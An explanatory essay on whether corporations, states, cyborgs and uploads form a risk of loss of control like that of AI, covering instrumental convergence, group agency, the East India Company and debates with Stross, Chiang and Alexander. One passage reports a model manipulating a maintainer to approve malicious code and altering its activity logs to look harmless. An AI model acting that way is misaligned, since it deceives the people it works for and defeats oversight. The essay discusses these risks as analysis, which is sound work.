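# Corporations, states, cyborgs and uploads as dangerous autonomous systems

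## What counts as an autonomous system with people in it

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a powerful system. Nearly everyone who uses the term has AI in mind, but some writers apply it more widely. They argue that corporations, armies and states can also come to pursue aims that nobody in particular chose, and that people who merge with machines or copy their minds into software could upset economic and military balances. Critics reply that this is a category error, because an oil company, whatever its faults, is a different sort of thing from a machine that can outthink everyone alive.

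Both camps borrow much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the dispute is hard to follow without it.

### Self-direction

A system is self-directed, roughly, if it has goals, acts on them, and keeps to them when its parts change or object. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent, which covers the first two conditions. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. An airline seems to fit, since it has booking data, a profit target and the power to change its fares. List thinks agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". He means the social kind literally, because he thinks social scientists could not make sense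 of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents with goals.

Whether an organisation keeps to a goal can depend on the people inside it. Suppose the marketing director of a cigarette company decides that her work is wrong and resigns. If the company replaces her and sells as many cigarettes as before, its aim did not depend on her. If her colleagues also resign and the company has to change course, its people still controlled its aim. Most real organisations fall somewhere between, so it is better to treat self-direction as a matter of degree. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and a set of rules, that turns individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. This structure can outlast the individuals. An organisation is a group agent if it forms judgments and pursues goals that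 nobody could infer from those of its members, though some philosophers, including Manuel Velasquez, hold that a company only ever carries out its members' intentions.

Self-direction alone is no danger. A village chess club can outlive its founders and ignore the complaints of half its members without threatening anybody.

### The standard argument about AI

The usual reasons for fearing a self-directed system come from thinking about AI, and they run in four steps.

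1. Developers build AI systems that have goals, and that plan and act on them with little supervision, because such systems are useful.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned: their goals differ from those of the people they affect or ought to serve.
3. Very different goals call for the same means, such as resources and survival, so a misaligned system will seek these whatever it finally wants. This is instrumental convergence.
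4. The system is more capable than the people who would like to stop it, so they fail.

Writers divide the argument into steps differently. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents a six-premise version as the "core argument" behind much of the concern. It has six premises because he argues separately for such points as the incentives to build these systems and the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 instances of a chain much like the four steps above, from 12 speakers.

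In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a very intelligent machine could have goals people would hate, or care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals a real system will have.

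Small misalignments are easy to find. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticises the argument as a whole, cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent acquired the goal of collecting keys while learning to open chests with them. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

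Instrumental convergence is supposed to turn such oddities into something dangerous. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom made this into a general thesis about intelligent agents and named five things that almost any final goal gives a reason to want:

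- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, since an agent whose goal has changed will stop working for the old one;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning makes for better plans;
- technological perfection, by which he means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition, since matter, energy and computing power serve nearly any purpose.

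A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could be dangerous without being hostile to people. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, people might get in its way, and it could use the matter in their bodies. A modest goal doesn't guarantee safety either. A system whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

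In discussing goal-content integrity, Bostrom points out that software agents could swap bodies, memories and skills so freely that it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. A company that keeps its purpose even after all its staff have been replaced seems similar.

Superior capability matters because people can deal with a misaligned system they can outwit. The extreme case is a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level, with no rival able to resist it. Bostrom's case for unlimited resource-seeking is strongest for a superintelligent singleton. He concedes that an agent with competitors of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that nobody yet fully understands the strategic complications. Companies and states nearly always have competitors.

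Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. He writes that money would help him with plenty of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no argument that does so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) grants that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formal argument for the convergence thesis, but holds that the critics have shown only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false. The bank example is relevant to organisations because the people in an army or a company already have scruples, and the question is whether those scruples still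 govern what the organisation does as a whole.

The experimental evidence about AI is patchy. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies found signs of most of the properties, but often in artificial settings, so the results may not carry over to real use. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a later model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cyber-security testing, it created several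 fake identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which seems fair for a single episode. It does weaken one of Thorstad's replies, because a good answer in a chat is poor evidence of how a model will act in a long task. Thorstad had asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it sensibly refused.

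### Where the human is

Four kinds of system put people into this picture, each in a different place.

People do the work of a corporation, an army or a state. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that a corporation can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could do. The corporation also needs people as staff and customers, which gives them some power over it, just as soldiers and taxpayers have some power over a state.

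In a hybrid organisation, people work beside AI systems and share decisions with them. At a bank, for example, a model might approve most loans while staff review only the applications it flags. The staff can overrule the model, but they never check most of its decisions. If the bank moves the remaining decisions to software too, it becomes an AI-run company. More than a decade ago, commenters on *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, debated where the power in such a mixture lies. One proposed that a team of humans with better and better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and could be a way to keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, not the people.

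A cyborg is a single person whose thinking or acting depends on machine parts joined to the body or brain. Mild cases have existed for years. *SRG 4* lists brain-computer interfaces that relieve Parkinson's disease, help locked-in patients communicate and let people control robot arms. The person keeps her own motives, but the machinery changes what she can do.

An upload is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. A firm might, for example, scan the brain of its best engineer and run a thousand copies of her on its servers. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another guide in the series, this would require a sufficiently detailed scan, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and enough hardware to run it. Nobody has uploaded a human. Researchers have mapped how all the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, but a working model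 needs more than a map of connections. Bostrom suggests that an upload might inherit the motives of its original, which would make it more predictable than an AI with an arbitrary goal, but he warns that uploading or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Copying also makes possible what the researcher Carl Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related uploads whose members accept deletion to further the group's aims.

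### Bostrom's forms and routes

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest, and he describes three forms it might take, which the guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The engineer's upload would be one if it ran on fast enough hardware. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperforms any present human group or individual. It does best on work that can be divided among many minds working at the same time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

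Corporations come closest to the collective form without reaching it. A company can design every part of a smartphone, as AISafety.info notes, but no number of employees can write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity. An organisation can also be slower than its own members. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, an employee can step in at once, but any thinking the company did about theft, through its procedures and incentives, happened months or years earlier. Organisations are also weaker because their members want different things. Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would not have that problem.

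A group can be highly intelligent without being wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation of very well coordinated knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but still neglects a few large dangers and collapses. He also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. By the same reasoning, a corporation with ordinary abilities is much more worrying if it can build something that surpasses it.

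Bostrom lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (uploading), the improvement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Uploads, cyborgs and group agents each match one route, and a hybrid organisation combines two. He expects emulation to succeed after enough gradual progress. He thinks interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence, because surgery is risky, the eyes and other existing channels are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. For organisations, he estimates that humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year, despite enormous effort, and he thinks that groups run by humans must work on human timescales.

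### What "a distinct class of risk" can mean

People who claim or deny that corporations or uploads form a distinct class of risk may mean any of three things.

One difference is the mechanism by which people lose control. An army whose soldiers obey a bad order fails differently from an AI that learned the wrong goal in training. People can also lose control without anyone seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause this, without any AI gaining control.

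Another is a different size of harm, which includes how long the damage lasts as well as how many people it reaches. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme that separates the severity of a loss of control from its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. A corporate disaster can be very severe, but a court or a bankruptcy can still end it.

The remaining possibility is that the risk calls for different remedies. Competition law and elections restrain corporations and states somewhat, but they do little to restrain a program that can copy itself to another server.

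How a system escapes control, how much harm it does and whether it needs its own legal remedy are separate questions. An AI-run company might escape control by exactly the mechanism of the standard argument, yet do no more harm than the same AI would do without a company. Legislators could still want a separate remedy, because a company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. When one writer says that corporations are already misaligned agents and another replies that no corporation could wipe out humanity, they may not disagree, because the first is talking about the mechanism and the second about the size of the harm.

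## The view that corporations and states are already out of control

The idea that an organisation is an artificial creature, stronger than the people who made it, is much older than computers. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 during the English Civil War, Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, an engine that moves itself by springs and wheels "as doth a watch". He wrote that craftsmen had imitated animals in clockwork, and that people had made the state as an imitation of man, larger and stronger than a natural man, to protect them. Magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are the nerves that move them, sedition is its sickness and civil war is its death.

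Hobbes, who pictured the state as a machine, wanted it to be powerful because he had seen what people do to each other when no state is strong enough to stop them. Later writers who borrowed the picture have mostly worried instead that the machine works very well and nobody can be sure of controlling it.

### Machines of flesh and blood

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), expressed this worry in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. He described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He thought that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it hardly matters that its parts are alive. He argued that people who hand decisions to such an organisation, like people who hand them to a computer, will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions.

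The computer designer Daniel Hillis took this further in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of essays inspired by Wiener. He pointed out that the organisations of Wiener's day could not have operated without telephones, telegraphs and tabulating machines, and that today's need databases and computer networks. He therefore calls organisations hybrids of people and information technology. He thinks they have their own goals, which depend partly on their members' goals but differ from them. He also thinks that talk of what China wants or what General Motors is trying to do is literally true.

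The boldest version of the view builds on Hillis. Large organisations are immensely powerful, behave in ways that no member planned, and now use machine agents to pursue their aims. Supporters of this version conclude that superintelligence is already here, in the form of "hybrid superintelligences" that shape what people want and pay attention to. They say humanity has lost much, but not all, of its control over these hybrids. "Superintelligence" is too strong a word, since the hybrids are being compared with single people and with organisations before computers, which is a lower standard than Bostrom's. But people could have lost much of their control over an organisation even if it is not superintelligent.

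In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to some time between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Before that, founders needed a royal charter or an Act of Parliament.

Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. Companies have different overt goals, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goals, but sometimes they do it by changing their surroundings. Car makers, for example, paid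 lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross describes car makers and the oil, road-building and insurance industries as a single system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year. No employee is essential to any of this, and a company can even remove a chief executive who damages it, as Harvey Weinstein's company had recently done.

This argument is clever because nobody has to choose the implicit goal. Companies that ignore revenue disappear, so the survivors are those that pursue it, whatever their founders intended. That is close to instrumental convergence. But a paperclip maximiser is frightening because it never has enough, and bankruptcy doesn't explain a drive like that, since it removes only companies that earn too little to survive. Stross's own figures also weaken his argument. He says that the typical life span of a corporation in the S&P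 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, largely because companies take each other over. If corporations are AIs with a drive for self-preservation, most of them are bad at preserving themselves, although their factories and brands often continue under the new owner.

Stross did not expect human-like, self-directed AI any time soon. He thought people were getting self-optimising tools that nobody can understand, and he looked to the history of companies to judge how such tools were likely to behave. Boing Boing (2017) summarised Stross's suspicion that technology billionaires fear runaway AI because they project onto computers what they half know about their own businesses. Its reporter and the writer Ted Chiang share the "slow AI" view.

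David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) gives the argument its fullest historical form. Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, thinks humanity has already handed control to artificial agents once, by building modern states and corporations over the past few centuries. These helped to end millennia of economic stagnation and more than double life expectancy. He calls this change the "First Singularity", after the moment at which some futurists expect AI to transform human life. He thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with earlier powers such as Rome or the medieval Church, because people can copy them from place to place. The same blueprint has made both Denmark and South Korea rich, though they have little else in common, and it works more or less regardless of who lives there.

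Runciman credits these machines with reducing poverty and disease, but he fears what else they can do. If the world ends through nuclear war or the exhaustion of natural resources, he writes, states and corporations will have done it, and "it won't really be us".

On his reading, however, Hobbes never gave the state a mind. The state moves without thinking, as a watch does. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would function even with a fool in charge. (Hobbes's text is a bit less tidy than this, since he calls equity and laws "an artificial reason and will".) But the state does have a superhuman capacity to act, so an organisation can be dangerous without being clever, as a nuclear-armed state with a mediocre government is.

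### Who acts when a company acts

Someone who thinks that only individuals act will find all of this irrelevant. On that view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend, and a company does nothing unless some person does something or sets up a machine to do it. The corporation that Stross calls a misaligned AI is then a large number of people who are greedy, careless or afraid of losing their jobs, and calling them a machine gives them an excuse. Runciman does believe that something more than individuals is at work, but he worries about a related abuse. People have often silenced dissenters by telling them that the group thinks otherwise.

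List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, replies by comparing group agents with gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because they cannot explain how things move without it, and List thinks social scientists have the same kind of revisable reason to believe that firms and states are agents. Economists model firms as profit maximisers, and theorists of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument doesn't imply that every group is an agent. Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a group with a goal doesn't help explain what they do, and List thinks that when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

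List also retells Philip Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the deaths, because the law focused on individual guilt and the failure was spread across the company. List would have held the company itself responsible.

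An individualist can accept the facts about the ferry and say that many small faults add up to a large one. Nor does it refute the individualist that modelling a group as a single agent is useful, since economists model households this way without supposing that a family has a mind of its own. To answer the objection, List and Pettit needed a case in which a group's view differs from its members' views on the same question, and they found one in the law courts.

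### Three judges

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if the contract forbade what he is accused of doing (p) and he did it (q), and all three judges accept that rule. In List's example, the judges hold the following opinions.

| | p | q | p and q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
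| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority contradicts itself even though each judge is consistent. It holds that the contract forbade the act and that the defendant did it, but denies that both are true.

List and Pettit explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) that the problem extends beyond majority voting, and they compare it with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting between three or more alternatives. Their own theorem shows that no procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts any consistent opinions the members may have, counts all members equally and treats all propositions alike.

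This is easy to check with three judges. If every judge counts equally and every proposition is treated the same way, only the number of votes matters. Every proposition in the table splits the judges two to one, and the court must accept either the proposition or its denial, so it can only side with the majority every time or with the minority every time.

1. The side with two votes wins. The court then accepts p, accepts q and accepts that "p and q" is false, which is a contradiction.
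2. The side with one vote wins. The court then accepts "p and q", on the vote of Judge 1, and also accepts that p is false, on the vote of Judge 3. That is a contradiction as well.

A consistent court therefore can't follow the majority on all of p, q and the verdict. It can vote on p and q and derive the verdict from the results, which makes the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he is not. Or it can vote only on the verdict and find him not liable, but then it can't give reasons without going against a majority on p or q. It could also let the senior judge decide everything, which would be consistent but would hardly count as a group view.

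In extreme cases the group can hold a view that none of its members shares. For example, a board of three might agree to launch a drug if it is safe, legal and profitable. One director doubts the safety, another the legality and the third the profit, and each accepts the other two points. The board votes on the three points separately and each passes by two to one, so the company launches the drug even though every director thinks it should not.

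This refutes the simplest kind of individualism, the view that a group's opinion on a question is just what most of its members think about it. But it is compatible with much of individualism, and List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes, taken all together, determine what the group thinks, given its procedure. Anyone who knew all the judges' opinions and how the court votes could work out the verdict.

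The court example involves judgments rather than goals, and a court that dissolves after deciding one case pursues nothing. But a similar problem arises when a group sets priorities. Suppose one director of a company ranks expansion first, then dividends, then research. A second ranks dividends first, then research, then expansion, and a third ranks research first, then expansion, then dividends. Majorities then prefer expansion to dividends, dividends to research, and research to expansion. To have stable priorities, the company must overrule a majority on at least one of these choices, as the court did.

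But an organisation with stable priorities can still be under its members' control. It would be out of their control if it kept pursuing a goal after they wanted to drop it, and neither example shows this. The three directors can see that the result of their votes is absurd and quickly cancel the launch. If procedures do stop people from changing course in practice, it's because the votes took place years apart or in different departments, or because nobody has the authority to reopen the question. List and Pettit's argument shows that this is possible, but only evidence about how real companies behave can show whether it happens.

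Even the modest conclusion has critics. Brian Flanagan (2017) argues that List and Pettit assume, without saying so, that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority. He rejects this assumption and concludes that group agency is real but, unlike individual agency, not rational. If he is right, corporations are not rational optimisers, but an incoherent organisation with a large budget can still do a lot of harm. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups exist at all. She contrasts List and Pettit's account with one drawn from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, which starts with how individuals align their intentions. Other philosophers have moved closer to Stross. At the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, Kendy Hess gave a keynote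 lecture subtitled "Organizational Structure as AI Technology".

### The East India Company

The East India Company is the strongest candidate for a company that got out of control. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trader, with soldiers to guard its warehouses. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its officers, led about 3,000 men to Plassey in Bengal and defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, most of which stood aside because its commander had joined a plot against his own ruler. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, whose forces had also lost to the Company, gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces, where at least twenty million people lived. Clive expected a surplus of £1,650,900 a year, when the British government's whole revenue was around £10 million.

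The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. It had about 18,000 troops in 1763. Estimates for 1803 to 1805 range from about 155,000 to 260,000 troops, most of them Indian. Britain had roughly 130,000 regular soldiers in 1803 and about 250,000 by 1813, so the private company's army was on the same scale as that of the state that chartered it. The claim in popular histories that it was twice as large depends on comparing the highest estimate with Britain's strength in 1803, just after a short peace with France. The Company conquered Mysore in 1799, Delhi in 1803, most of the Maratha lands by 1818 and the Punjab in 1849. By the 1850s it governed most of the subcontinent, directly or through dependent princes, and took in around £30 million a year.

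Early in the Company's rule, a famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770 and killed between one and ten million people. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor there, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that the net taxes collected in 1771 were still higher than in 1768. Collectors had used force to keep revenue up.

Parliament took control in stages, over 85 years.

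- In 1773 the Company was nearly bankrupt and needed a government loan of £1.4 million. Parliament granted it, and in the Regulating Act of the same year set up a governor-general and council for Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters from India.
- Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on war, taxes and government. It also declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the wish, honour and policy of the nation.
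- The Charter Act of 1813 ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea. The Act of 1833 ended its monopoly of trade with China and made it close its commercial business altogether.
- In 1858, after much of the Company's Bengal army had rebelled, the Government of India Act transferred its territories and armed forces to the Crown. The Company itself lasted until 1874.

Much of the East India Company's history fits the view that organisations escape control. Most of its conquests came after Parliament had condemned conquest. In 1783 the Commons passed a tougher bill than Pitt's 1784 Act, but the Company campaigned against it and the king pressed the Lords to reject it. The bill failed and the government behind it fell. The Company stopped trading after 1833 but survived for another quarter of a century by governing India. By then it was about as self-directed as an organisation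 can be, since its founders were long dead and it had lost the purpose they gave it.

The East India Company is an imperfect example because it rarely behaved like a single agent. The directors in London mostly wanted trade and dividends, and complained about the cost of the wars. Richard Wellesley, the governor-general who conquered Mysore and Delhi, fought them anyway, and a letter took about half a year to reach him. Clive made £234,000 for himself out of Plassey. An individualist can explain a lot of the Company's history by the ambition of men like these, who were too far away to supervise. That is also a loss of control, but there the organisation failed to control its members, while Stross and Hillis describe an organisation whose goals override those of its members. The Company's tax collection after the famine is better evidence for their view, because it was the ordinary business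 of the whole organisation.

The Company was also always subject to the power of the British state. It depended on a charter that Parliament could refuse to renew, its directors and shareholders lived largely in Britain, and it never used its army against the government in London. Once Parliament had the votes to abolish the Company's rule, it did so by statute.

But Parliament is part of a state, which Hobbes and Runciman consider another artificial agent. Ministers acted in 1773 mainly because the Company was running out of money, and in 1858 because it had lost control of its soldiers. For the people of Bengal, the 1858 Act changed who owned the army and the tax offices. They had no vote in the Parliament that passed it, and British rule lasted until 1947.

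## The charge of a category error

People who call the comparison with AI a category error make one of two logically independent complaints. Some say the comparison is false, because corporations lack the abilities that would make a superintelligent machine frightening. Others say it proves nothing, because AI could be dangerous whether or not corporations resemble it.

### How far a corporation resembles a superintelligence

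*Corporations vs. superintelligences* is the most detailed attempt to show that the comparison is false. This entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, compares corporations with an advanced AI one ability at a time.

Corporations do best on work that can be divided among many people, such as designing an airliner, which Boeing does far better than any single engineer could. Other work, such as playing Go, can't be divided this way. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it would have chosen its strongest player to compete. Its other employees would have been little help, and it would probably have lost to the world champion.

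Arbital also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game, and later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move. The World hardly played like 50,000 minds thinking together, though. From the 10th move to the 50th, it followed every recommendation of one adviser, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, who collected and sorted everyone else's analysis.

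Later games fit this picture. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025, 143,000 players drew with Magnus Carlsen with the help of five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that they nearly lost the game on the fifth move, when 35% voted for a move that loses a piece and a sound move won by only 700 votes. A draw with the world's top player is impressive, but another strong grandmaster could also hope to draw with him.

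Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains why corporations are slow by distinguishing throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to finish any one piece. He compares a corporation to a disk sent by post, which holds a vast amount of data but takes several days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments sometimes manage to control corporations.

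An AI might also improve the algorithms it thinks with. A corporation thinks mostly with human brains, which it can't redesign, and its attempts to improve its procedures tend to produce bureaucracy. Arbital adds that very few corporations have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues instead that organisations do work to enhance their cognitive powers, since they hire analysts and use analytic software. That is true, but a new analyst doesn't make the next one cleverer. Companies that develop AI are an exception, because each version of their software can help to build the next.

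Another consideration is coherence, the degree to which a system's parts work towards the same goals. Suppose a corporation could profit by assassinating a rival's chief executive. The employees who arranged it would risk prison, and much of the profit would go to other people. According to Arbital, tobacco companies have at times behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but they consist entirely of people who might balk if someone proposed turning them into paperclips. Corporations also pursue instrumental goals such as survival only some of the time, because their executives can be lazy and their employees won't do everything possible to save the firm.

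The last item is strategic skill. Arbital holds that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their own chief executive. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and its share price may fall as soon as it does something stupid. A superintelligence, by contrast, might use tactics that no human has imagined.

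Much of this contrast comes from Arbital's choice of comparison, a paperclip maximiser that thinks far faster than people, multiplies into perfectly cooperative copies and has the goal of killing everyone. Nobody has built such a machine, and Arbital claims only that one could have these advantages. The comparison confirms that corporations are not superintelligent, but it doesn't show that they are less dangerous than existing AI systems.

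### The best idea in the company

Miles has a more precise argument about the limits of corporate intelligence. Some tasks, such as thinking of a strategy, don't split into parts. A company can ask everyone for ideas and choose one, but it will never do better than the best idea that a member has and the others recognise as good.

How much does a larger staff help? Suppose that each person has one idea, that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), that nobody's idea depends on anyone else's, and that the company always picks the best. Mathematicians call the average quality of the winning idea the expected maximum of N draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for it, in standard deviations above the average idea:

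(0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 people, ln N is 4.61 and its natural logarithm is 1.53. The bracketed term is 1.258, and its fourth power is 2.5. The table also includes two small groups from a University of Washington list and a value from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for a group slightly larger than humanity.

| People | Expected best idea (standard deviations above average) |
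| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.4 |

A staff of a million is 10,000 times as large as a staff of a hundred, but its best idea is less than twice as far above average, because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. Ideas more than 3 standard deviations above average are about 17 times rarer than those more than 2 above, and ideas more than 5 above are about 110 times rarer than those more than 4 above.

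Miles simulated this, but his figures are too low. He assumes ideas have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and reports averages of about 107 for two people and 125 for a hundred. The correct averages under those assumptions are about 111 and 150. The correction makes companies look better, but each extra employee still adds less than the one before.

Miles admits that the model overstates companies' abilities in other ways, since people tend to have similar ideas and nobody can be sure of spotting the best one. The second problem is large. If managers' ratings of ideas correlate at 0.5 with the ideas' real quality, the idea they choose will, on average, be only half as far above average as the table suggests. A company of a million people would end up with an idea 2.4 standard deviations above average, slightly worse than the one a hundred people with perfect judgment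 would choose. Kasparov's opponents had this problem on the 54th move, when one of their advisers suggested a move that would have saved the draw and they voted for a losing move instead.

The model underestimates companies in one respect, because the people in it never build on each other's ideas. A commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations distinguishes minds that work in parallel from minds that someone has organised, and sees no reason why clever enough organisation couldn't produce deeper thought than any member is capable of. An airliner is some evidence for this, because it combines thousands of good ideas, each of which only the relevant specialists had to recognise, into something nobody could have thought of alone. But no one has shown that organisation can produce a single insight that is beyond every member. Miles's argument works for ideas that have to occur whole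 to one person, and it isn't clear how much of business or war depends on those.

### What a resemblance can prove

Other critics accept the comparison but object to what people conclude from it. Their main target is the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang argues that many technologists find it plausible because they already know entities like this, namely technology companies, which try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the consequences.

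Chiang says the strawberry-picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. He grants that corporations "don't operate autonomously, of course", and that the people in charge presumably have insight, but he thinks capitalism pushes those people to replace their own judgment of what is good with the market's. His example is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

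Chiang rejects the theory that technology companies talk about AI to distract people from their own conduct. If that were true, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fears are probably sincere but come from technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, not from a real threat. He worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

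The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the resemblance. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a superintelligence might pursue its goal just as relentlessly. Facebook's employees know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denies, however, that this resemblance makes fears about AI absurd. He compares the argument to saying that black holes don't exist because the Pentagon's budget is the real black hole. He thinks Chiang's version is worse, because companies and AI really do work in similar ways. He likens it to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concluding that nobody will ever build one.

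Alexander is equally critical of the claim that technologists are projecting their own faults onto machines. He gives the example of a therapist who hears a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decides that she is the one who hates them, and then learns that the husband has been abusing them. People can find such resemblances anywhere, so they are poor evidence. Alexander also points out that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Alexander in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) and calls Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur.

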